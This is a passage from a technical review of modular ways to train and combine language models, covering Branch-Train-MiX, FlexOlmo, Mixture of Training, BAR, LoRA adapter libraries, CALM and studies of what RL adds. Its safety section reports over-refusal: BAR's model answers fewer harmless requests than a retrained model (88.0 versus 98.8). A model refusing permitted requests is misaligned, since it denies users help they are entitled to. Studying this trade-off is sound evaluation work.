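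The specialists lost much of their ability outside their own subjects. The mathematics model's score on school problems rose from 14.7 to 39.5, but its score on a trivia test fell from 58.5 to 37.1. The combined model avoided most of this loss. Its average over several kinds of test was 47.9, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama 2 7B, 43.4 for a Branch-Train-Merge collection of the same specialists, and 44.5 for a standard model that continued training on the same data.

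That last comparison slightly favours the mixture, which used 11.1 billion weights per token while the standard model used 6.7 billion. But a version that used only one expert per token, and so also used 6.7 billion weights, still scored 47.3. The extra computation per token therefore explains little of the lead, though the mixture had about three times as many weights to store.

A closer test of separate training is to compare it with sparse upcycling, which copies one model's feedforward parts several times and trains the copies together from the start. In experiments by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, sparse upcycling scored 47.3 with 1,007 GPU-days, and Branch-Train-MiX, which trains the experts separately first, scored 47.9 with 926. Separate training processed more than twice as many tokens with similar compute, but scored only 0.6 points higher.

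The joint stage took 23% of the compute in Branch-Train-MiX and seems mostly to have trained the router and corrected the averaged attention layers. In a shorter trial, freezing the experts during this stage left the average score unchanged at 34.7, which suggests that they needed no further training. Without a penalty for uneven use of the experts, the router hardly used the code expert, and the score on one coding test fell from 27.4 to 19.5.

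The origin of the experts matters even less when the assembled mixture is trained for longer. Lou, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *DivMoE* (October 2026) with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained four specialists on 10 billion tokens each, then trained the assembled mixture on 500 billion. Branch-Train-MiX scored 50.8, and a mixture made from slices of a single model scored 50.5. With another small base model, the scores were 35.5 and 35.1. These differences are too small to be strong evidence for Branch-Train-MiX, particularly as it had received 8% more tokens.

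Their own method did better, with 54.3 and 37.4. It cuts each specialist's feedforward parts into two smaller experts and forces the router to select experts from different domains for every token. This suggests that separately trained specialists can be more useful than copies if the router has to combine them. But more than 90% of the tokens after the split went to joint training, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether separate training can replace joint training.

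### Experts trained on data that nobody pools

Another drawback of joint training is that someone must hold all the data. A hospital or publisher may be willing to share an expert trained on its records or archive, but not the data itself. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, describes a mixture of experts that avoids pooling the data.

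The researchers first trained a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text, which took three days on 512 GPUs. Each data owner turns this model into a small mixture with two experts, both copied from its feedforward parts. One expert stays frozen, as do the attention layers, while the other trains on the owner's data. Every owner's expert therefore learns to work with the same frozen expert, which makes the owners' experts more likely to work together later. A variant without this arrangement scored 38.8 on average, compared with 46.7 for the complete method before any tuning of the combined router.

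The router is normally the part that most needs joint training, because it compares experts. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each expert and computes how well that vector matches the internal signal for the current token. FlexOlmo splits the router's training among the owners too. Each owner makes an initial vector by averaging numerical summaries of its documents, then trains the vector alongside its expert, with the public expert's vector held fixed. To assemble the final model, a developer just puts the vectors together in one table.

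Because each owner's vector has been trained against only the public one, a specialist can score too high on text outside its field. If a token's scores are 2.0 for the public expert, 2.6 for mathematics and 2.3 for code, both specialists beat the public expert, but the code expert may do so only because the token is unlike ordinary web text. FlexOlmo therefore subtracts a margin from each specialist's score. With a margin of 0.4, mathematics falls to 2.2 and still beats the public expert, while code falls to 1.9 and doesn't. Owners can also agree to a short round of router tuning on public documents that resemble their private ones, which raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

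For the full model, Shi and colleagues trained seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The subjects were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. The researchers held all of the data themselves and simulated the private collections, so the experiment tests the training method but not whether real owners would cooperate.

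They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. Their average scores rose by less: 30% in a smaller test with three added experts (from 36.9 to 47.8) and 24% with all seven (from 42.4 to 52.4). In the smaller test, two thirds of the rise came from mathematics and coding, where the public model scored only 8.1 and 1.0. The public model was trained mainly on general web text, so it was bound to improve quickly in those areas.

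FlexOlmo outperformed earlier merging methods by 10.1%, a figure that matches the averages. Branch-Train-Merge was the best of the earlier methods, scoring 43.4 in the smaller test and 47.6 in the larger one. Branch-Train-MiX scored 40.0, but the test's rules put it at a disadvantage by limiting its joint training to public data.

The most informative comparison is between FlexOlmo and a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data together. Both started from the public model, so the comparison measures only the effect of separating the later training. With the same number of training FLOP as FlexOlmo, the standard mixture could process half as much data and scored 46.3, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8. With twice the FLOP, it could process all of the data and scored 51.5. FlexOlmo therefore made better use of limited compute, but it scored almost four points lower than the standard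 mixture did with enough compute to train on everything jointly.

An outside test of the released experts gave less favourable results. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) combined the public expert with the six available specialists. The combined model averaged 45.46 on general tests with four experts active, but 41.30 with all seven active. Shi and colleagues had found that performance levelled off after four experts, but they reported this for one test of academic knowledge and had an additional expert for educational texts.

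Pirchert and colleagues then compressed each specialist into a low-rank adapter on top of the public expert, without further training. The average score rose to 47.18, while the total number of weights fell from 33.27 billion to 10.75 billion. The best mixture reduced the news expert by 99.96%, leaving it nearly identical to the public expert on these tests. The researchers chose the amount of compression using some of the same tests, which may inflate the result, but scores also improved on most of the other tests. Much of what the full-size experts had learned evidently did not help general ability, and some of it hurt. The mathematics expert was an exception, becoming slightly worse even with the mildest compression.

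### Switching experts off

Separate experts also let a user remove the influence of a particular collection. In FlexOlmo, the user deletes the expert and its vector, with no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. A publisher whose licence expires could withdraw its expert in the same way. Removal is also appealing as a safety measure if a dangerous ability is confined to one removable part.

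The guarantee covers only data that the shared model never used, as Li and colleagues point out about Branch-Train-Merge. Removing a domain's specialist raised perplexity on that domain by an average of 9.4 points when the seed phase had included all eight domains, and by 13.6 when it had used only JavaScript code. The first rise was presumably smaller partly because the other models had kept knowledge from the seed phase. For FlexOlmo, researchers used a classifier to remove news and creative writing from the public corpus, but a classifier can miss some documents.

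Sharing an expert also reveals a little of the data behind it. In one test, the researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo produced a close match to the original text for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on the collection. The researchers recommend stronger privacy methods for owners whose data is sensitive.

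### Splitting a model by depth

All of these designs give each part a different subject. *Mixture of Training* (Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts a single model into blocks of consecutive layers. This is closer to dividing pretraining itself, since no block is a working language model and each has to learn its share of a general task. The study, mostly by researchers at Google, trained a model with 12 layers and 1.3 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text.

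Layer 7 needs input from layer 6, which another team is still training. To solve this problem, the researchers first train an aligner, a small four-layer model, in the ordinary way. They then train the lower block, layers 1 to 6, beneath the top half of the aligner, and the upper block, layers 7 to 12, above the aligner's bottom half. In both cases, the aligner's layers stay frozen and the combined model learns to predict the next token. The two blocks can train at the same time without exchanging anything. Afterward, the researchers discard the aligner's layers, stack the two blocks, and usually train the whole model together for a while.

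Before any joint training, the stacked model had a perplexity of 38.9 without an aligner. With an aligner and the same data for both blocks, the perplexity was 20.3, and it fell to 19.3 when each block had different data. The aligner mattered even more when there were more blocks. A model split into four had a perplexity of 478.2 without an aligner and 28.5 with one. The blocks evidently need a common representation for the signals that pass between them, much as the domain experts in FlexOlmo need a common frozen partner.

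The table gives the compute in EFLOP (10^18 FLOP). Training the aligner took 29.7 EFLOP.

| Training schedule | Perplexity | EFLOP without the aligner | EFLOP with the aligner | Tokens, excluding the aligner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 15.0 | 268.4 | 268.4 | 33.6 billion |
| Two blocks, no joint training | 19.3 | 128.2 | 157.9 | 26.2 billion |
| Two blocks, short joint training | 15.9 | 159.7 | 189.4 | 30.1 billion |
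| Two blocks trained longer, longer joint training | 15.0 | 255.3 | 285.0 | 47.1 billion |

The last schedule matches the ordinary run's perplexity, but it takes 16.6 EFLOP more once the aligner is included. A developer could spread the cost of the aligner over several models. If R separate models use the same aligner, each one costs

255.3 + 29.7/R

The compute per model is below the 268.4 EFLOP of an ordinary run only if R, the number of models sharing the aligner, is greater than 29.7/13.1, or about 2.3, so at least three models have to share it. With three, each model takes 265.2 EFLOP, about 1% less than an ordinary run, and with any number of models the saving can't exceed 4.9%. The researchers have not yet reused an aligner in this way, so these figures assume that it would work equally well each time.

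The method also used 40% more text to reach the same perplexity, 47.1 billion tokens instead of 33.6 billion, and the aligner had 10 billion of its own. This hardly matters for a small model, but a leading developer that already trains on most of the good text it can find might struggle to supply 40% more.

The schedule that reached a perplexity of 15.9 used 189.4 EFLOP, 29% less than the ordinary run. Sabry and colleagues point out that they did not train an ordinary model with the same compute, so it is unknown which would reach a lower perplexity. Their tests of larger aligners offer some evidence, because an aligner is itself an ordinary small language model. One with eight layers reached a perplexity of 16.4 with 118.4 EFLOP, which is better than the two blocks achieved before joint training and took less compute. Interpolating between this model and the full ordinary run, on a logarithmic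 scale for compute, suggests that an ordinary model might reach about 15.6 with 189.4 EFLOP. This is a rough estimate from two models of different sizes, but it gives no reason to expect the schedule to save compute.

Saving time is a more promising benefit. Sabry and colleagues estimate that the last schedule would be 1.7 times as fast as the ordinary run if both blocks trained at once. They calculated this from the number of layers rather than measuring it, and they left out the aligner. Including the aligner's training, at the same time per layer, reduces the figure to about 1.4. The estimate also assumes extra chips for the second block, which a developer could use to speed up an ordinary run instead. The method would have a clear advantage only where an ordinary run can't make good use of more chips, or where the chips are too far apart to communicate quickly.

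### How much came before the split

The designs differ greatly in how much of the training they actually divide.

| Design | Before the split | In separate parts | Together afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, main test | Half of the updates | Half of the updates | None |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 2 trillion tokens | 453 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
| FlexOlmo | 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens per expert | None, or 5 billion tokens for the router |
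| Mixture of Training, matching schedule | Only the aligner, 10% of the compute | About two thirds of the compute | About 22% of the compute |

Branch-Train-MiX used almost four fifths of its training tokens before splitting the model into separate experts. The share was about 70% in FlexOlmo's main experiment and about 98% in a later one. In the later experiment, Shi and colleagues started with a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and added experts for mathematics and code, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model that continued from the same point with equal training compute, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

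These two designs are therefore better described as modular mid-training. They are good evidence that several teams can extend an existing base model at the same time and combine the results. That supports the weak claim, in which one large run serves more releases. They provide little evidence on whether developers can do without the large run, because every expert gets most of its ability from it.

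Branch-Train-Merge and Mixture of Training are the relevant evidence for the strong claim, but both experiments are very small. At roughly six FLOP per weight per token, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10^24 FLOP. The ordinary run in the Mixture of Training study took 2.7 × 10^20, about 4,000 times less. That study's main results also come from single runs on one dataset. Perplexity is its only measure of quality, and a model can match another's perplexity but still be worse at reasoning or following instructions.

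Work from 2026 has extended these ideas without closing that gap. The largest model in the study by Lou and colleagues has 12 billion weights in total and grew from a pretrained model of 4 billion. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, trained a mixture of experts with 2 billion weights on 16 GPUs connected over the internet. Each machine trains only some of the experts, but the machines regularly exchange updates, so the parts are never fully separate. *Decentralized Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies fully independent training to models that process both images and text, and treats its use for language models as already established. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the modular approach to post-training, which starts from a finished base model.

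None of these experiments was near the scale of a leading model. The largest separately trained part, Meta's code specialist, took only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP on top of its pretraining, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3. One reason to think larger tests might go better is that the speed advantage in Branch-Train-Merge grew with model size. But quality could get worse, since experts that train for longer have more time to diverge from each other.

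## Experiments on adding skills to a finished model

Training a finished model on a new skill can damage its knowledge and its existing behaviours, such as following instructions, holding a conversation and refusing some harmful requests. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) says that standard post-training entangles such behaviours, so changing one tends to break others. Retraining on all the old and new data together avoids the damage, but the developer has to repeat it for every new skill.

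In April 2026, researchers at Ai2 and two universities proposed BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. BAR adds each skill as a separate expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The design borrows heavily from FlexOlmo, but BAR's experts go through post-training as well as mid-training.

### How BAR adds a skill

The researchers started from a 7-billion-weight model based on Olmo 2, Ai2's previous generation of models. Their starting model had already completed pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and RL on following precise instructions. They added four skills: mathematics, code, safety, and tool use, which means calling outside software in an exact format. The data for these skills was mostly newer and better than the data used to train the original model.

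As in FlexOlmo, each skill gets its own mixture of two experts. One, called the anchor, is frozen and holds the finished model's feedforward weights. The other learns the new skill, starting from the weights the model had before post-training. The experts for mathematics and code went through mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL. Those for tool use and safety received only supervised fine-tuning. The four training runs are independent of each other.

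The experts also share some layers, including attention. FlexOlmo kept all of these frozen, but this worked badly for post-training, so BAR unfreezes them gradually:

- During mid-training, only the new expert's feedforward weights change.
- During supervised fine-tuning, the layer that turns tokens into vectors and the layer that produces the final probabilities change too. Tool use needs this because its function calls contain new special tokens. With these layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. With them unfrozen, it scored 46.4.
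- During RL, every shared layer can change. When the researchers kept the shared layers frozen, the mathematics expert's reward stayed flat.

Each training run therefore ends with a slightly different copy of the shared layers. To assemble the final model, the researchers put the anchor and the four new experts side by side and average the shared layers that diverged. They then freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from all domains.

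The assembled model scored 56.2 in mathematics and the separate expert scored 55.8, although averaging should weaken the changes RL made to the attention layers. Only the mathematics and code experts went through RL, so if all four copies count equally, the average contains a quarter of each expert's changes. RL probably made only small changes to the shared layers, or the expert's own weights held most of the skill.

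### Composition or better data?

New skills usually come with new data, so a higher score alone does not show that separate experts are a good idea. The most informative comparison is with a single model trained on the same data. The researchers tested BAR and six alternatives on 19 benchmarks in seven categories, and the overall score is the average of the category scores. The table omits two categories, knowledge and reasoning, where most of the models differed little.

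| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR with all experts | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Retraining with post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
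| Continual post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Weight merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Weight merging with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR improved on the original model by 17.8 points, and full retraining by 19.2. Nearly all of BAR's gain therefore comes from the new data and the extra training. Splitting the work into experts instead of training a single model lowered the overall score by 1.4 points. Compared with full retraining, BAR scored 9.7 points lower in code and 4.5 lower in chat, but 3.6 higher in safety.

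The researchers emphasise that BAR scored 1.3 points higher than retraining with post-training only. However, BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training on the new data, which the retrained model lacked, and those two categories account for BAR's lead. The comparison therefore mainly shows that mid-training helps. The result would still matter to a developer who could use BAR but not full retraining, which the researchers argue is often impractical because it requires the original pretraining checkpoint. But BAR's new experts also start from pretrained weights, so a developer who has only the finished model can't follow the recipe exactly either.

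Branch-Train-MiX is a better test of BAR's design because it used the same data and training stages for each domain. BAR's lead of 2.4 points comes entirely from code, and both methods average about 49 in the other six categories. The researchers think the shared anchor keeps BAR's experts closer together, so they combine better, while fully independent experts can score higher in single subjects. The mathematics scores fit this explanation.

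Merging separately trained specialists by simply averaging their weights improved on the original model by 5.6 points when the specialists had no mid-training. When their separate training included mid-training, the merged model could hardly do anything, and solved 0.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. The theory predicts this result if mid-training moves the specialists far apart. Continual post-training, in which a single model learns one domain after another, scored much higher than merging, but it also lacked mid-training.

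BAR did not preserve all of the original abilities. The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the paper's abstract says that updates cause no degradation to existing domains. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, by about half as much. Freezing the anchor keeps its weights unchanged, but the model's answers also depend on the new experts and the averaged shared layers.

A stable average can also hide losses on individual tests. Going from only the mathematics expert to all four lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 40.0 to 31.6, and raised the score on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, from 75.8 to 80.8. These changes nearly cancel out in the average mathematics score, which stayed between 56.2 and 58.5 as the researchers added experts one at a time. They take this stability as evidence that the experts do not interfere with each other.

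### Replacing one expert

BAR's main practical attraction is that a developer can replace one expert without changing the others. The researchers tested this by replacing their code expert. The old one was trained on older datasets without RL, while the new one was trained on newer data at every stage and with RL. They kept the other experts fixed and retrained the router.

The replacement raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. Its chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than 0.5. For a company that updates one skill at a time, this is good evidence that the training required grows linearly when parts are added separately, at least with four domains and a fixed base.

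Better data produced most of the gain. The old code expert scored 29.7 on its own, while the new one scored 49.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 50.4 after RL, so RL added only about one point. Composing the new expert into the larger model preserved most of this improvement without disturbing the rest of the model.

Mathematics improved instead because the researchers added RL, keeping the mid-training and fine-tuning data the same. This raised the separate expert's score from 41.9 to 55.8 and the combined model's from 43.2 to 56.2. The other categories again changed little.

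The exact size of these gains is uncertain. In the paper's detailed results for the code replacement, the upgraded model averages 48.3 on the two coding tests, not 49.9, which would reduce the gain from 16.5 points to 14.8. Differences of one or two points between methods, including BAR's narrow lead over retraining with post-training only, are therefore weak evidence.

### Safety scores before and after the safety expert

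The safety score averages five tests. Four measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past its training. The fifth measures how often the model answers harmless requests.

The original model scored 51.3. With the mathematics expert added, the score was 69.5. It rose to 72.4 with code, 74.9 with tool use and 94.0 with the safety expert. The first three experts raised the score even though none of them had safety as its subject.

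The increases depended on what else was in each expert's fine-tuning data. The researchers mixed the data for each skill with the general conversations and instructions they had used to train the original model. They also trained versions on the skill data alone, before any RL.

| Expert | Safety score, subject data only | Safety score, with general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 72.7 |
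| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics alone reduced the safety score from 51.3 to 43.2, although nothing in mathematics encourages harmful answers. The score on HarmBench, one of the refusal tests, fell from 52.8 to 32.2. The chat score fell further, from 48.9 to 15.7. Adding general data prevented most of these losses and also raised the mathematics score from 33.6 to 41.9. A team that adds an expert to another company's model would therefore need that company's general fine-tuning data or a good substitute, and many companies don't publish theirs.

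It is unclear why general data raised safety so far above 51.3, since the original model had trained on it too. The original model's later RL rewarded it for following instructions exactly, which may have made it more willing to follow harmful ones.

The researchers argue that isolating each skill protects safety. Ordinarily, RL on mathematics and code comes after safety training and can erode it, because there is no equivalent RL for safety. Consistent with this argument, BAR scored 94.0, compared with 92.8 for retraining with post-training only and 90.4 for full retraining. But continual post-training scored 93.1 without isolation. The measurements also vary. For example, the anchor and mathematics expert together scored 75.4 in one of the paper's tables and 69.5 in another, perhaps because of router training.

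The individual tests suggest that BAR's model refuses more requests of every kind than the model retrained with post-training only. It averaged 95.5 on the four refusal tests, compared with 91.4 for the retrained model. But on the harmless requests it scored 88.0, compared with 98.8 for the retrained model and 100 for the original. The category average doesn't show this trade-off.

### The costs of keeping five experts

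BAR worked best with all five experts active for every token, and its router decides only how much each one contributes. It therefore doesn't save computation per token as mixture-of-experts models usually do. The researchers label the model 5×7B, but it has fewer than 35 billion weights because the experts share their attention layers. If the experts are the same size as FlexOlmo's, the total is about 25 billion, more than three times as many as in the original model.

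With four active experts, the overall score was 48.2, only slightly below the full model's. It fell to 36.8 with three experts and was 38.8 with two. With three, the model scored 16.5 on code and 19.5 on mathematics, where the original model had scored 23.6. The researchers suggest splitting each expert into smaller ones to give the router more choice, but they have not tested this. For now, each new skill increases the computation needed for every answer, even for users who never need the skill.

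Training an expert also takes more compute than training an ordinary 7-billion-weight model, because the frozen anchor has to run alongside it. If the developer changes the anchor, all the other experts have to be retrained, as with any parts built for one base model.

### Adapters as smaller parts

LoRA adapters make the parts much smaller. In one layer of a network, a matrix of weights W turns an incoming signal x into an outgoing one. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two narrow matrices, A and B:

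output = Wx + s·ABᵀx

Here, s sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, A and B have four columns each and together contain 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W. A developer with hundreds of adapters needs a way to choose among them.

*Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arrow, a method for choosing which adapters to use for each token. For each adapter, Arrow finds the direction in which an incoming signal would produce the largest correction. It then compares the token's signal with these directions and gives more weight to the adapters whose directions match best. This requires neither a trained router nor the adapters' training data.

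Suppose three adapters have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the token's signal is (3, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives scores of 3, 2.6 and 1. Arrow ignores any minus sign on a score because an adapter responds equally strongly to a direction and its opposite. If Arrow keeps the best two adapters, the softmax formula turns their scores into weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, and the layer blends the two adapters in those proportions. Arrow repeats this at every layer for every token.

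Ostapenko and colleagues trained an adapter for each of 256 language tasks on Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights. On ten new tests, Phi-2 alone averaged 63.8. A plain average of the adapters raised this to 64.8, and Arrow raised it to 66.6. Full fine-tuning on all the tasks together reached 65.6. Arrow and full fine-tuning used the same tasks, so about one point of the gain comes from composition. With the larger Mistral 7B, Arrow scored 64.4, compared with 63.1 for a single adapter trained on all the tasks.

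The best result for Phi-2, 67.4, came from a less modular library, for which the researchers grouped tasks whose adapters had similar weights and then trained one adapter for each of ten groups. Joint training apparently helps similar tasks but causes interference between dissimilar ones. But grouping requires someone to hold all the data, which removes one of the main reasons for separate training.

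These adapters all came from one team, with consistent settings. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) found public adapters far less useful in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They collected 958 adapters that users had uploaded for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks with 100 examples each. The model averaged 46.7% alone, 47.1% when it reused the adapters through Arrow, and 65.7% with a new adapter trained on each task's 100 examples.

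The best method in the study combined the new adapter with 30 public ones, adjusted their weights on the same examples, and reached 67.5%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the contents of the public adapters with random numbers, the result was still 67.2%. The extra two points therefore came mostly from fitting the blend, and hardly at all from the skills in the public adapters. Adapters the researchers trained on related tasks did help, but the benefit disappeared as they removed the most relevant ones, so a large public library is of little use unless it contains something very close to the task.

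### Two skills in one problem

A library chooses a suitable part for each input, but some problems need two skills at once. In *LoRA Soups* (2024), Prabhakar, Li and colleagues studied word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which a model has to solve by writing a short Python program. They trained one adapter on mathematics and another on code, both for an early Llama model with 7 billion weights.

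Their method, CAT, adds the two corrections together and learns how strongly to apply each one in each layer:

combined correction = α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ

The adapters stay frozen, so training adjusts only α₁ and α₂ and needs about 5% of the original data. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the code adapter 8.0% and the mathematics adapter 14.2%. CAT solved 21.1%, compared with 18.8% for a single adapter of equal total size trained on both datasets.

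Choosing the better adapter for each problem could not produce this result. The code adapter raised the base model's score by about 2.1 points and the mathematics adapter raised it by about 8.3. Even if these gains came from entirely different problems and neither adapter lost any of the base model's successes, the two would solve only 16.3% of the problems between them. About 5% of the problems therefore needed both skills together.

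Three results make CAT's lead over joint training less impressive. A plain average of the two adapters scored 19.1%, almost the same as joint training, so CAT's advantage came from fitting the adapters' strengths layer by layer. The jointly trained model also sometimes failed to answer with a program, while the merged models answered with one at least 99% of the time. In a trial with three different prompt formats, joint training beat every merging method. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that training on mixed data is still the better choice for larger numbers of skills.

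They also combined an adapter trained on a game manual with one trained to follow instructions, and tested the result on questions about the manual. CAT answered about 32% correctly, compared with 25% for joint training. A model that could look up passages in the manual answered 69% correctly, which suggests that a search tool can be much better than fine-tuning for adding facts.

### Joining two frozen models

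Merging adapters requires a common base model, but CALM, introduced in *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues at Google, 2024), joins models of different sizes and leaves both unchanged. It takes the internal signals from every fourth layer of a small specialist model and converts them to the size used by a larger model. New attention layers then select the relevant signals and add them to the larger model's. Only the conversion and attention layers need training.

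The clearest evidence that CALM combines skills comes from an artificial task. The researchers trained a small model to memorise 25,000 pairs, each a text string and a number. It recalled them with 98.1% accuracy but could hardly do arithmetic, while the larger model could do arithmetic but knew none of the pairs. On arithmetic problems with the strings in place of numbers, the small model scored 0.7% and the larger one 0%. Joined by CALM, they scored 84.3%, although the examples used to train the connection covered only a fifth of the strings.

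The benefit was smaller on real code. The researchers joined a small model specialized in code to a general model and compared the result with further training of the general model on all the small model's training data. On HumanEval, a coding test, the general model scored 16.4, CALM 22.5 and further training 24.3. The gap between CALM and further training was much wider on a second coding test, where they scored 32.2 and 43.0. But further training made the general model worse at explaining code in words, and it scored 29.0 compared with CALM's 32.6.

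Bansal and colleagues also replaced the specialist with an untrained model with random weights, and the HumanEval score was still 20.1. More than half of CALM's 6.1-point gain on that test therefore came from the new layers and the data used to train them, which was a small sample of the specialist's data. On the other coding test, the random model gave no improvement, so the specialist's knowledge mattered there. CALM also has to run both models for every token, so it is most useful where a company has a specialist it can't retrain or whose data it can't share.

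## Experiments on how far fine-tuning depends on the base model

Every method of adding skills described so far starts from a pretrained model. The strong claim for reuse holds only if later training can keep adding new abilities, rather than just developing those the base model already has.

### Pass@k and what RL adds

RL usually raises a model's scores in mathematics and code. The model may now solve problems it could not solve before, or it may reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

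Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 60% of its attempts and never solves B, so its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%. But given 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A at least once, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Its average pass@100 is therefore about 93%, while the trained model's is 50%. RL has made the model less useful to someone who can run 100 attempts and check them all, even though it is much better on a single attempt.

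Luck would make an estimate from exactly k attempts unreliable, so researchers sample a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible choices contain no correct attempt, and pass@3 is 53%.

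Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained by RL on problems with checkable answers, a method often called RLVR. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models generally overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

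They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others at several points during the run.

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7, with three of the six slightly above the base model. Pass@256 fell clearly only when they continued one of these runs. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times. A company with a larger and more varied set of problems might not see the same decline.

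One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed four that the base model had solved.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. But they may have judged validity generously. In one answer that the paper prints as an example of correct reasoning, the base model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel out. The results for code are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full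 set of tests by luck.

The way RL works makes a limit of this kind plausible. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt relative to the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. If the base model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight give a useful signal.

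Distillation avoids this limit because the teacher supplies solutions that the student would rarely find on its own. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k they tested. Later training can therefore add new abilities, but in this case they came from a much larger model with its own pretraining run.

### Longer and better-aimed RL

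One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they studied were too short or too narrow. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports prolonged RL on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that training could continue. The model improved on strong baselines by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Greater reliability, without new abilities, could also produce these gains in ordinary scores. But Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite the related ProRL study as evidence that RL can help on artificial reasoning tasks where base models do very badly.

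Zhang and his co-authors tried to settle the question with small models whose training they could fully control. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained it with RL on problems of a chosen length and tested it on problems with up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step was right, so guessing the final result was not enough.

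For problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. For longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

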